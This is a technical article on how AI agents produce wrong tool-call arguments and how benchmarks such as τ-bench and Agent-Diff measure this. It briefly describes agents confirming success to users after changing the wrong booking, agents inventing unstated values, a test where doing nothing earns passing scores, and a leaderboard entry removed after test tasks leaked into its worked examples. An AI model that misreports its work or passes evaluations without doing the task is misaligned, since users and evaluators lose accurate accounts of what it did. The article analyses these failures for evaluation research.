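# When AI agents call tools with the wrong arguments: causes, measurement and consequences in booking, calendar and payment systems

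## How a language model calls a tool and what can be wrong in the call

An AI agent is a language model that can act through outside software by making tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, written by the model as text, that names an outside function and supplies its arguments, which are the values the function works with, such as a date, an amount or a booking number. Agents use these calls to move restaurant reservations, edit calendars and pay for things on people's behalf. A call can be well formed and still name the wrong person, day, amount or action, and the software that receives it will usually carry it out. Such mistakes can arise from an ordinary user's ordinary request, without any attacker.

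### The loop

The model never runs anything itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model emits a structured request, other software does the work, and the result flows back into the conversation. In more detail:

1. An application sends the model its context, which is all the text the model has to go on when it writes its next output: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and a description of each available tool.
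2. The model writes either an ordinary reply or a tool call.
3. The surrounding software reads the call, checks it and runs the function with the arguments in it.
4. The software adds the function's result to the context.
5. The model runs again on the longer context and writes either another call or a final reply.

A tool's description is its schema, a machine-readable list of its parameters (the named slots that arguments fill) that gives the type of each and marks which are required. OpenAI's guide for GPT models, *Function calling*, says these descriptions go into the system message, the same block of text that holds the developer's instructions. The model's context therefore holds only a few lines of text about a tool. Anthropic's guide states that Claude never receives the code behind a developer's tool, only the schema and whatever the tool returns. If moving a booking permanently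 gives up the old table, the model cannot be sure of this unless somebody wrote it in the description.

### Friday's dinner

Take an invented restaurant-booking service. On Monday 7 December 2026 a user types "Move Friday's dinner with Alex to 8." Among the service's tools is this one:

```json
{
  "name": "reschedule_booking",
  "description": "Move an existing booking to a new date or time.",
  "parameters": {
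    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_id": {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
      "time": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^([01][0-9]|2[0-3]):[0-5][0-9]$"},
      "party_size": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 12}
    },
    "required": ["booking_id", "date", "time", "party_size"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The user gave no booking number, so the model first calls a search tool, which returns two records. BK-4471 is a table for four on Friday 11 December at 19:00, under the name Alex Moreno. BK-4519 is a table for two on Friday 18 December at 19:30, under the name Alex Chen. The user means this week's dinner, and the right call is:

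```json
{
  "name": "reschedule_booking",
  "arguments": {
    "booking_id": "BK-4471",
    "date": "2026-12-11",
    "time": "20:00",
    "party_size": 4
  }
}
```

Very little of this appears in the user's sentence. The model gets the date by combining "Friday" with today's date, and it takes the booking number and party size from the search result. Only the 8 comes directly from the user, and even that could mean eight in the morning, the 8th of December or a table for eight.

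The table below shows versions of the call, each with one fault. A form error breaks the schema, so software can reject the call. A call with a value error satisfies the schema but contains a value the user did not intend.

| Fault | What changes in the call | Kind | What the booking system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown parameter name | `"guests": 4` in place of `"party_size": 4` | Form error | Rejects it |
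| Wrong type | `"party_size": "four"` | Form error | Rejects it |
| Missing value | no `time` at all | Form error | Rejects it |
| Invented default | `"party_size": 2` | Value error | Accepts it; four people arrive at a table for two |
| Wrong date | `"date": "2026-12-18"` | Value error | Accepts it if a table is free |
| Another Alex's booking | `"booking_id": "BK-4519"` | Value error | Accepts it if a table is free, and moves the dinner with Alex Chen |
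| Wrong tool | `cancel_booking` with `"booking_id": "BK-4471"` | Value error, in the tool's name | Accepts it; the dinner is gone |

Researchers have drawn up finer taxonomies of these faults, but the split between form and value decides what a machine can catch unaided.

The distinction is a little less clear than the table suggests, because a booking system also enforces rules that are not in the schema. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to outside systems, separates two kinds of rejection. Protocol errors cover unknown tools and malformed requests. Tool execution errors cover badly formatted dates, values out of range and breaches of business rules, and they go back to the model with an explanation so that it can try again. In the specification's example, the server refuses a departure date in the past and returns a message giving the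 current date. A sensible booking service would also have refused 4 December, last Friday, if the model had written that, and it would refuse a booking number that does not exist. These checks catch a wrong value only when it is also impossible, so they would not catch a mistaken booking for two on 18 December.

The schema helps to produce the invented party size. The user never mentioned a number of guests, but `party_size` is required and must be an integer. If the model fails to copy the 4 from the search result, it still has to write a number, and "dinner with Alex" suggests two. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, developers who use the strict setting must mark every field as required, and the model returns a value for each. Developers can allow null for a field that is really optional. In the dinner schema, null could mean "leave the party size as it is", so the model would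 not have to guess. In its function-calling guide, OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. In its example, if an earlier menu has already fixed the order number for a refund, the code should pass that number along and the tool should have no parameter for it.

### Constrained decoding

Developers can also prevent form errors with constrained decoding, in which software restricts the model's output to text that fits the schema as the model writes it. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual algorithm. A checking program tries adding each possible next token to the text so far and returns a mask, which has a one for every token that would still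 satisfy the constraints and a zero for the others. The software sets the probability of every token masked with a zero to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and draws the next token from them. If token *j* has probability *p*ⱼ and mask value *m*ⱼ, its new probability is *m*ⱼ*p*ⱼ / Σₖ *m*ₖ*p*ₖ.

In that formula, any two tokens that the schema allows both have a mask value of one, so masking does not change the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose the correct party size is 4. The model has just written `"party_size":`, and its probabilities for the next token are 0.5 for a quotation mark, 0.3 for 2 and 0.2 for 4. The schema requires an integer, so the probability of the quotation mark drops to zero, while that of 2 rises to 0.6 and that of 4 to 0.4. The output is now certain to be a number, but the model is still more likely to write 2 than 4.

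In this made-up case, the mask may even have done harm. Without it, the model would probably have opened a quotation mark and might have written "4", the right number in the wrong type, which the booking system would have returned for another try. Instead, the system accepts a call for two people. In experiments on small models, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) likewise found that constraints helped when they removed syntax failures without disturbing the task, and hurt when they turned visible format failures into valid but wrong decisions.

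Anthropic and OpenAI both offer the technique as a setting in the tool definition. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Without the restriction, the model might supply "two", or "2" in quotation marks, instead of the number 2. The restriction ensures that the argument is a whole number, but the model can still miscount and enter 2 when three people are travelling. OpenAI warns that output under its version "can still contain mistakes".

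Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how many calls are still wrong when a schema constraint enforces their format. Verma ran three small open models with and without the constraint on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test that compares a model's call with the expected function and arguments. Qwen3-8B's share of validly formatted calls rose from 84.5 to 100 percent. Its share of correct calls rose about a third as much, from 52.0 to 57.5 percent, and Verma reads that gain as calls that were already right in substance but in a form the scorer could not parse. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and their shares of correct calls stayed at 55.5 and 54.5 percent. Even with perfect formatting, each of the three models got more than four calls in ten wrong. Larger models should get fewer wrong, but the masking works the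 same way in them.

Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, show which errors a schema constraint removes and which it leaves. Diffusion models fill in many tokens at once, so they had to enforce the schema on the whole sequence instead of masking from left to right. On a part of the Berkeley test built from live queries, the constraint raised one model's accuracy from 63.9 to 71.5 percent. It removed a parameter spelled `PerPage` instead of `perPage`, a nonexistent function name, and a typo in `directed_by`. It could not help when a user asked to set an air conditioner to cool mode without naming a fan speed or temperature, and the model supplied a high fan speed and 24 degrees, both legal under the schema. Some of the remaining failures come from strict scoring. The scorer rejected the location "Yosemite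 National Park, Mariposa, CA" because it expected "Mariposa, CA", though a real weather service might well have handled the longer version.

Restricting a model to a list of permitted tool names can cause errors when the right output is no call at all, because the list may have no entry for that. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) identifies this as the answer such a list is most likely to exclude. Adding an entry for "none" does not fully solve the problem. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) included one, and the constraint raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool selection score on one test from 49.5 to 78.1 percent. But on a reliability test, a smaller Qwen model's score fell from 83.6 to 60.9 percent, probably because the list pushed it towards naming a tool even when none fitted.

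### Reads, writes and three ways to go wrong

A read call only fetches information, like the search that found the two Alexes, while a write call changes something outside the model, such as a reservation or a balance. In a post on tool labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes how a server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, so that an application can let the harmless calls through and ask the user to confirm the others. The standard treats an unlabelled tool as one that writes and may be destructive. The labels are unenforced hints, so a server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files.

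Entity binding is the step that ties a phrase such as "dinner with Alex" to one record in an outside system. The schema cannot check whether the record is the right one, because BK-4471 and BK-4519 are both valid strings. When a task takes several calls, the model also has to maintain the binding, since under the Model Context Protocol specification it must carry an identifier from each call to the next.

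Misrouting means sending a request to the wrong tool, skill or sub-agent, such as sending a request to book dinner to `cancel_booking`. It can change data that the user only wanted to read. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks about notes tagged "household" and the agent calls the function for updating a note instead of the one for fetching notes.

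Instruction drift occurs when an agent loses an earlier instruction or keeps following a withdrawn one. Suppose a user asks to move a dinner to 8, then says "actually, leave it at 7". If the agent still moves it to 8, every argument in the call matches something the user asked for. Agents are more likely to lose instructions in long histories. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, cite tests of web agents in which success rates of 40 to 50 percent on short tasks could fall below 10 percent when the same task was part of a longer history, mainly because the agents lost track of the original objective.

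### No reader in between

A person who reads a wrong date in a language model's answer may notice the mistake, check the date, or not act on it, but a program that receives a wrong date in a write call acts on it. Albayaydh and colleagues report the term "functional hallucinations" for such errors, in which an action looks plausible in structure but is wrong in meaning. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that applications show users a tool's inputs before the call goes out and let them refuse it, which gives a person a chance to catch the error. Human approval matters most where the agent is spending money.

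The mistake can then go unnoticed in the loop. Suppose the model picked BK-4519. The booking service moves that table to 11 December at 20:00 and returns a success message, which is added to the context. The model then probably outputs something like "Done, your dinner with Alex is now at 8 on Friday", which is what the user hoped to read. The seven o'clock table for Alex Moreno is still booked but will go unused, and a week later Alex Chen will arrive at the restaurant without a booking.

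## The airline service tests: scoring an agent that changes real-looking reservations

When an agent moves the wrong Alex's dinner reservation, the conversation ends pleasantly and only the booking system's records show the mistake, so a tester has to check those records to catch it. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched a test of this kind, τ-bench (tau-bench), in June 2024. The agent staffs the service desk of a fictional airline or shop, talks with a simulated customer and changes reservations or orders in a database. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left. Grading an agent by the final contents of the outside system is called state-based scoring. Two successors, τ²-bench in 2025 and τ³-bench in 2026, kept the airline and added other businesses.

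### The airline's desk

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline database with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read the database and six that write to it, and there are 50 tasks.

A second language model acts as the customer, working from a private script that gives the reason for the call, what the customer does and does not know, and how to respond to offers. In one script, Sophia Silva wants to fly from Chicago to Philadelphia on 26 May, on the same flight she took on 10 May, but she does not know its number. She wants to bring Kevin Smith along and will spend up to $500, but will travel alone if the price is higher. She will pay only with one of her travel certificates. The script's general guidelines tell the customer model to reveal facts gradually, as the agent asks, so the agent has to ask for or look up most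 of what it writes into the booking call.

The agent also receives the airline's policy, which runs to several pages. Before any change to a booking, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. A reservation can have at most five passengers, and the customer can pay for it with at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket. The policy includes a warning that the airline's software does not check the rules for changing flights or cancelling, so a forbidden change will go through. A real booking system would probably enforce many of these rules itself.

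### One booking and its bag

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that writes grading programs, describes one airline task in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The customer, Mia Kim, first asks to remove a passenger from an existing reservation. The policy lets customers change who travels but not the number of passengers, and the reservation does not qualify for cancellation, so the agent must leave it unchanged. She then asks to book the cheapest nonstop round trip between New York and the West Coast in basic economy. She wants no insurance and all the free baggage she can have, and she wants to use up her smaller gift card first.

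In a successful run, the agent left the old reservation unchanged and booked flights HAT069 and HAT276 for $106, with one free checked bag. The number of bags is the hardest of these values to get right, because Mia never states it. The agent has to find the line in the policy that matches her membership level (silver, according to her profile) and the cabin she asked for.

| Bags in the booking call | How an agent could arrive at the number | Result |
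|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uses the allowance for a regular member in basic economy | Fail |
| 1 | Uses the allowance for a silver member in basic economy | Pass |
| 2 | Uses the allowance for a silver member in economy, or a gold member in basic economy | Fail |

All three are whole numbers, so the two wrong ones are value errors that no schema would stop. If the agent writes 0, the new reservation has the right flights, passenger and payments, but one field differs from the correct database, so the task fails and the agent gets the same score as if it had booked nothing. The two mistakes would affect a real Mia differently, because the policy lets customers add checked bags later but never remove them.

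Zhang and colleagues found a model making the first of these mistakes while writing a grading program rather than making a booking. They gave a coding agent the task, the tools and the starting database, but not the airline's policy. The agent assumed that basic economy comes with no free bags, so its program marked the correct booking wrong because it included one.

### How the comparison works

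Each task comes with a reference solution, which is a list of the tool calls that a correct agent would make. The scoring software runs those calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database that the tested agent left. A task can have other requirements too. The software may look for certain calls in the record, or search the agent's messages for a piece of information that the customer needed, such as a price. Each task declares which of these checks count, and the agent must pass them all:

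score = 1 if the final database equals the reference database and every other declared check passes; otherwise 0.

State-based scoring lets the agent choose its own steps. An agent that looks up Mia's profile twice, or searches for flights before asking about her gift cards, ends with the same database as one that follows the textbook order. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding harmless steps, such as an extra read call, to the reference solutions of 146 airline and banking tasks, and the scorer never failed a task because of them. It is also hard for an agent to pass by claiming work it hasn't done. If it tells Mia her flight is booked without booking it, the database won't contain the reservation.

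### Eight customers in a row

An airline receives the same kind of request from thousands of customers, and an agent that handles it correctly once may get it wrong the next time, because language models generate text partly at random. The τ-bench family therefore reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. Coding tests often use the similar-looking pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That suits programmers, who can discard failed attempts, but an airline agent's failures affect customers. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

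If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent.

Testers do not know the true chance, so they estimate it from a limited number of trials. Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. The estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* trials in which every trial succeeded. With three successes in four trials, six pairs of trials are possible and three of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/6, or 50 percent. Squaring the success rate of 3/4 would give 56 percent. That is too high on average, because it amounts to drawing two trials with replacement, so that a successful run can count as its own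 partner. For any particular group of *k* independent trials, the chance that all succeed is exactly *p*ᵏ, where *p* is the chance of success on one. The formula averages over such groups, so its expected value is *p*ᵏ as well.

The benchmark's figure is the average of these estimates over all tasks, so agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^8 scores. An agent with 90 percent average success has a pass^8 of 43 percent if its chance of success is the same on every task, and this is the lowest score possible at that average. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and has an 80 percent chance on the rest, its pass^8 is about 58 percent. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90 percent. A steep fall from pass^1 to pass^8 therefore points to intermittent mistakes, while a flat line points to tasks that the agent never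 gets right.

Barres and colleagues ran each task four times, so they could estimate up to pass^4. Scores fell faster with *k* on their new telephone-support tasks than on the airline tasks.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available, succeeded on fewer than half of τ-bench's tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was under 25 percent. A year later Barres and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on shop, airline and telephone-support tasks. In the telephone-support tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode.

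The newest version is τ³-bench, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026. It has 375 tasks, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* page. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, introduces a bank whose agent must find the right rules among 698 internal documents before it acts. For the airline, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on common tests, keeps a smaller set of tasks with the faulty ones removed. It lists scores for that set under *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

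| Date | Tasks | Agent | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | τ²-bench, shop | GPT-4.1 | 74% |
| 2025 | τ²-bench, airline | GPT-4.1 | 56% |
| 2025 | τ²-bench, telephone support | GPT-4.1 | 34% |
| March 2026 | τ-bench, 26 clean airline tasks | Best agent listed | 83.1% |
| March 2026 | τ³-bench, bank | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | About 25% |

The rows come from different sets of tasks, so the rise from 56 to 83.1 percent on the airline reflects better test questions as well as better models. Stronger models have come out since March 2026 and would probably do better. Difficulty with searching explains only part of the bank's low figure. When Sierra gave the agent the exact documents it needed, the success rate rose to just 40 percent, so the agent often had the right rule and still took the wrong action.

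Princeton's page also lists a score for how consistent each agent's outcomes are over repeated runs. The most accurate agent scored 0.77. An agent with 78.5 percent accuracy scored 0.50, while one with 32.1 percent accuracy scored 0.69, presumably because it failed the same tasks each time.

Speech makes these tasks harder. Sierra reports that text agents with reasoning score about 85 percent on the tasks it uses for voice, while voice agents score 26 to 38 percent over realistic phone lines. If the agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code, the lookup fails and so does every step after it.

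### Wrong answer keys

A state-based test depends on correct reference databases, and many of the original ones were wrong. Princeton's page on the full airline set, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known faults in their grading or wording. The other 26 make up the clean set. Some answer keys had values of the wrong type or the wrong passenger details, and others included cancellations that the policy forbids. Some tasks were impossible to carry out because they referred to dates already in the past.

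*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, gives two examples. In the shop, a customer may exchange an item only for a different version of the same product, but the answer key required the agent to exchange item 8069050545 for itself. At the airline, a customer complained about a delayed flight but did not want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows compensation for a delay only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed the task.

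Cuadron and colleagues also found tasks in which the instructions did not specify which argument was correct. For example, a customer with several cards on file asks to pay "with the credit card". The answer key lists only one of them, so an agent that picks another fails. A real customer-service agent should ask which card to use, but in the test, asking helps only if the simulated customer's script includes an answer.

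Cuadron and colleagues released revised versions of both the airline and shop tests, and Sierra used Amazon's work in τ³-bench, along with fixes from Anthropic and others. According to release notes quoted by Future AGI, a software vendor, the new version includes more than 75 task fixes. Anyone comparing scores needs to know which version produced them, because some right answers were marked as failures on the old tasks.

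Faults in the testing setup can also raise scores. In December 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed one type of agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* page because the file of worked examples given to the agent contained tasks from the test.

### Customers who forget their lines

The simulated customer is also a language model, and it makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation in a sample and mark only the customer's errors. In 100 airline conversations, they found 47 errors, including 13 critical ones that made it impossible for the agent to complete the task.

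The most common errors, with 19 cases, broke the rules of the conversation, for instance by combining a message with a tool call, and usually did little harm. The customer invented or misstated a detail in 15 cases, left out a condition from its script in 11, and ended the conversation too early in the remaining two. Most of the critical errors came from the missing conditions. In one conversation, the customer was supposed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable. The agent reported that economy class was sold out on that flight and offered to look for another. The customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not search.

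The scorer counts all of this against the agent. If a customer forgets to mention a condition, the agent makes the booking without it, and the database then differs from the reference just as it would if the agent had misunderstood. At a rate of 13 critical errors per 100 conversations, even a perfect agent would pass only 87 percent of attempts. If the errors fell at random across tasks, its pass^4 would be 0.87⁴, or about 57 percent, and the tester would attribute the customer's unreliability to the agent.

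Those counts come from conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both customer and agent, and newer models probably follow their scripts more closely. The design of the task also affects the number of errors. In telephone support, the customer has a simulated phone whose settings determine what the customer can truthfully report, and the annotators found 8 errors in 50 conversations, 3 of them critical.

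### Credit for doing nothing

The corrected answer to the certificate task contains no write call. The agent should look up the customer, explain the rule and leave the database unchanged. The database would also be unchanged if the agent never answered the customer.

Zhang and colleagues measured how common this is by scoring a "do nothing" attempt at 146 airline and banking tasks. Their audit came after the 2026 corrections, since the banking tasks first appeared in τ³-bench. On 24 tasks, all from the airline, the reference solution changes nothing in the database. One of these also requires the agent to tell the customer something specific, but doing nothing gets full marks on the other 23. A program that never did anything would therefore pass 46 percent of the 50 airline tasks, ten percentage points less than GPT-4.1 scored on the 2025 version. Its pass^8 would also be 46 percent, since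 it would do the same on every attempt.

These tasks are still worth having because a customer who pushes for a forbidden refund is a realistic problem, and an agent that gives in and writes to the database fails. But the scorer cannot distinguish an agent that refused for the right reason from one that misunderstood the request, called a search tool with the wrong name and gave up. Only the tasks that require a booking call test how well an agent fills one in.

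Zhang and colleagues also tested the scorer with near-misses, which should fail. They made these by removing one step from each reference solution or changing one argument to a neighbouring value. On 89 of the 146 tasks, the scorer caught every near-miss, accepted the correct solutions and rejected the empty one. On another 33 tasks, it rejected the empty solution but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it caught only 53 percent of them. An agent that gets one argument off by one on those tasks has almost an even chance of passing, although state-based scoring should be good at finding this kind of error. State-based scoring also can't detect a wrong argument in a call that leaves the database unchanged, so a task has to check for that separately.

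### Changes to calendars and files

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, apply state-based scoring to office software. They built working copies of four services (Google Calendar, the messaging service Slack, the file store Box and the project tracker Linear) and wrote 224 tasks for them. The agents write short programs that call the services directly instead of filling in a tool schema, but they can get the arguments wrong in the same ways. In 147 of the tasks, the request does not contain the identifiers the agent needs, so the agent has to search for the right file, person or event.

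One calendar task takes at least seven calls. The agent must create a calendar called "Cosmic Voyagers HQ", give a colleague named Yuki permission to edit it, and add a watch party for a meteor shower on Saturday at midnight. It must find out when Oleksandra is free on Saturday evening and schedule a second event then. It must also set the location of the party and delete a cancelled event from the user's main calendar.

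Instead of comparing the result with a complete reference database, the scorer works out what changed. It records every table before and after the run and derives three lists:

- records that exist only afterwards, which the agent added;
- records that existed only before, which the agent deleted;
- records with the same identifier but different contents, which the agent modified.

The task's author then writes requirements for these lists. In the dinner example from the previous section, the requirement would be exactly one modified booking, BK-4471, with a new time of 20:00. The task fails if a required change is missing or if the agent makes a change that no requirement covers, apart from changes to fields the author has told the scorer to ignore, such as the time of the last update. If the agent moved BK-4519 instead, the task would fail on both grounds.

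Pysklo and colleagues present this second rule as an advance on τ-bench, which they say checks only the intended change. That seems to understate what τ-bench checks. If the final database must equal the reference database, an agent that books Mia's flight correctly but also cancels a stranger's reservation fails that test too. The second rule improves on τ-bench by being more flexible. A task's author can accept any meeting title or any free half-hour by leaving that field out of the requirements, whereas a complete reference database contains one particular value for each field.

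Of the nine models tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, passing 76 percent of the tasks, while Llama 4 Scout passed 29 percent. The paper also gives each model a score out of 100, which can rank the models differently. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.9 and Gemini 3 Flash 73.8, but Grok passed 52 percent of the tasks and Gemini 67 percent. Grok probably met most, but not all, of a task's requirements more often. Six correct changes and a deleted appointment may be worse for the calendar's owner than no changes.

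### Which argument was wrong

The test scores a whole conversation only as a pass or a fail, even though the conversation may have included a dozen tool calls. When Mia's task fails, the score does not show whether the agent gave her the wrong number of bags, charged the larger gift card first, booked the wrong flight, removed a passenger it should have kept, or lost the customer halfway through. A developer would fix each of these errors differently.

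An agent can also pass despite making a mistake. If it sets a wrong date and then fixes it, the final database may be correct, although a real airline might already have sent the customer two confusing emails and charged for a change.

Cuadron and colleagues looked for the source of failures by comparing the calls in each run with those in a successful one. They counted how far the numbers of write and read calls each differed from the reference, and used logistic regression to estimate how each difference affected the odds of success. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing write call cut the odds by 87 percent for GPT-5, 91 percent for Qwen3-Thinking and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. For read calls, the reductions were 4, 11 and 19 percent. If Claude had a 90 percent chance of success on a task, or odds of 9 to 1, one extra write call would lower that chance to about 26 percent, and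 one extra read call would lower it to about 88 percent.

The result supports paying special attention to write calls, which made up only 14 to 18 percent of all steps. But part of it follows from the scoring, because the test grades the database, which an unnecessary write call almost always changes and a read call cannot. The analysis also misses wrong arguments, the errors that matter most here, because it only counts calls. An agent that makes the one booking required but enters the wrong number of bags has a difference of zero.

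Another way to find the cause of a failure is to change the test and see whether the failure goes away. In a telephone support test, Barres and colleagues removed the customer and gave the agent all the tools and a written summary of the problem. GPT-4.1's pass rate was 18 points higher than in the normal version, and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Those failures, at least, came from having to work through another person, not from an inability to solve the problem. Even without a customer, success still fell as tasks required more actions.

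A list of changes like Agent-Diff's is more specific. For Mia's booking, it would show a new reservation with zero bags where the task required one, which is enough to identify the field but not to explain why the agent entered zero. The agent may have looked up the wrong membership level, read the wrong line of the policy, or filled in a default without looking anything up, and all three leave the same record in the database.

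## Where wrong arguments come from: experiments on how models fill in parameters

To find out why an agent booked Mia's flight with zero bags, researchers can change something it reads, such as a line of documentation, and see whether its arguments change too. Xiong, Huang and colleagues did this in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) for the three places a value can come from: the user's request, the tool's documentation and the results of earlier calls.

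### Five kinds of wrong argument

Three annotators sorted the faults in calls that ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, made on an existing test set. They revised their categories until they agreed almost perfectly, ending up with five.

| Category | The request | What the model did | What the tool did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Guess the gender of an Alex from the United States | Sent the name without the country | Accepted it; the answer ignores the country |
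| Redundant information | Suggest tech jobs for a project manager | Limited the search to the United States | Accepted it; the search leaves out other countries |
| Hallucinated name | List the threads on page 5 of a message board | Wrote `page_size`, which the tool does not have | Rejected it |
| Task deviation | Show the first three articles on dark matter | Asked for articles with the IDs 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Rejected it |
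| Specification mismatch | Find searches related to "Bitcoin" worldwide | Set the region to "world" | Rejected it |

Hallucinated names and many specification mismatches are form errors. Redundant information is a value error. Missing information can be either, depending on whether the schema requires the parameter. Task deviation covers values that do not match the request, such as a wrong region, time or ID. The tool rejected the dark matter call, but it would probably accept most such values. In another of the paper's examples, the user asks about Australia and the model sets the region to "US".

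A rejection can also lead a model to try a worse value. After the tool rejected "world", the model tried "COUNTRY" and then "US", although the user had asked about the whole world. The tool rejected "US" too, but if it had accepted it, the result would have covered only the US.

Some mismatches are so small that a person would not count them as mistakes. *TOUMAII* (2026), a collection of paired good and bad calls, includes two requests for the price of Bitcoin that differ only in whether the currency is written "usd" or "USD". A case-sensitive service would reject "USD".

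### Changing one input at a time

Xiong and colleagues collected 600 runs from each of four models and used the original calls as the reference. They then made 15 changes to the inputs, one at a time, which gave 9,000 altered runs per model.

- **Documentation (six changes):** They deleted the descriptions of required parameters, deleted the examples, substituted descriptions from unrelated tools, stated the wrong data types, swapped two descriptions, or changed their order.
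- **User's request (four changes):** They removed the first or last detail, replaced details with roundabout phrases, or added distracting information.
- **Earlier results (five changes):** They replaced field names with meaningless ones such as "Object_1", added a prefix to IDs, switched between two styles of writing field names, or cut off the final character so that the format broke.

The table shows the percentage of runs with a task deviation after some of these changes.

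| Change | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus | ToolLLaMA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detail removed from the request | 58.2 | 51.3 | 41.7 | 55.2 |
| Details replaced with roundabout phrases | 27.3 | 28.2 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Wrong data types in the documentation | 46.0 | 49.0 | 14.2 | 37.8 |
| Descriptions from unrelated tools | 27.8 | 26.0 | 11.7 | 18.7 |
| Meaningless field names in results | 18.3 | 19.3 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
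| Field names in another writing style | 19.0 | 20.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

The last row is a useful baseline because writing `order_id` as `orderId` should not make the parameter harder to understand. GPT-4o-mini's calls still deviated in a fifth of runs, but much of this may be ordinary variation between runs, since the published table has no column for unaltered inputs. Removing a detail from the request raised the deviation rate above this baseline by about 31 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 54 for ToolLLaMA.

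When a request lacked a detail, the models often made up a value. A person would probably have asked about it, but nobody could answer questions in these single-turn tests. Albayaydh and colleagues report the same behavior in an earlier test of ambiguous instructions, whose creators attributed it to training models to predict the next token. Some removals did no harm. Without the "ja" in "Japanese language (ja)", the model could still work out the code. In other cases, it found a tool that could supply the missing information.

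Xiong and colleagues also compared the text of the wrong values with the reference values. When they removed a detail from the request, only 4 to 11 percent of the wrong values closely resembled the right ones. When the documentation gave wrong data types, 29 to 58 percent did, so the models often had nearly the right content in the wrong form. Wrong data types also caused specification mismatches in 20 to 24 percent of runs, while no other change caused them in more than 7.4 percent. Deleting the descriptions of required parameters mostly led to missing information, in 22 percent of ToolLLaMA's runs and 15 percent of GPT-4o-mini's.

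From these results, Xiong and colleagues attribute hallucinated names to the model itself and the other four categories mainly to the inputs. Hallucinated names stayed below 4 percent under all 15 changes, but none of those changes altered a parameter's name in the documentation, which is the input most likely to affect this error. The division between inputs and model is also a little artificial for missing details, because the user left something out but the model filled the gap instead of asking.

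In the office-software tests from the previous section, Pysklo and colleagues found that giving agents the relevant documentation raised their average pass rate by 7 percentage points and their rate of recovery from parameter errors by 21 points. But Claude Haiku 4.5's score on calendar tasks fell by 12 points.

### An earlier list of seven

*TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already sorted tool-use errors into seven types, using 150 queries with human-annotated solutions. The types cover the whole process of calling tools, while Xiong and colleagues looked only at arguments.

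| Fault | Xiong and colleagues | Kokane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent parameter name | Hallucinated name | Incorrect argument name |
| Wrong data type | Specification mismatch | Incorrect argument type |
| Legal value that does not fit the request | Task deviation | Incorrect argument value |
| Required argument left out | Missing information | Incorrect argument value |
| Limit the user never asked for | Redundant information | No separate type |
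| Nonexistent function | Not covered | Incorrect function name |
| Output that software cannot read | Not covered | Invalid format |
| Too few calls | Not covered | Insufficient API calls |
| Same call repeated | Not covered | Repeated API calls |

Kokane and colleagues' software checked the format, names and types in each call and returned any errors to the model so that it could try again, but it could not check the values themselves. When a user wanted jokes about food, GPT-3.5 set the category to "workplace", and the call passed every check. The best model, GPT-4, completed 73 percent of the tasks. Weaker models often left optional arguments, such as sort order, at their defaults.

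Form errors have since become a smaller part of the problem. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) found that wrong types and invented parameters were rarer than other errors in every model tested, and concluded that the main difficulty is now getting the meaning right rather than the syntax.

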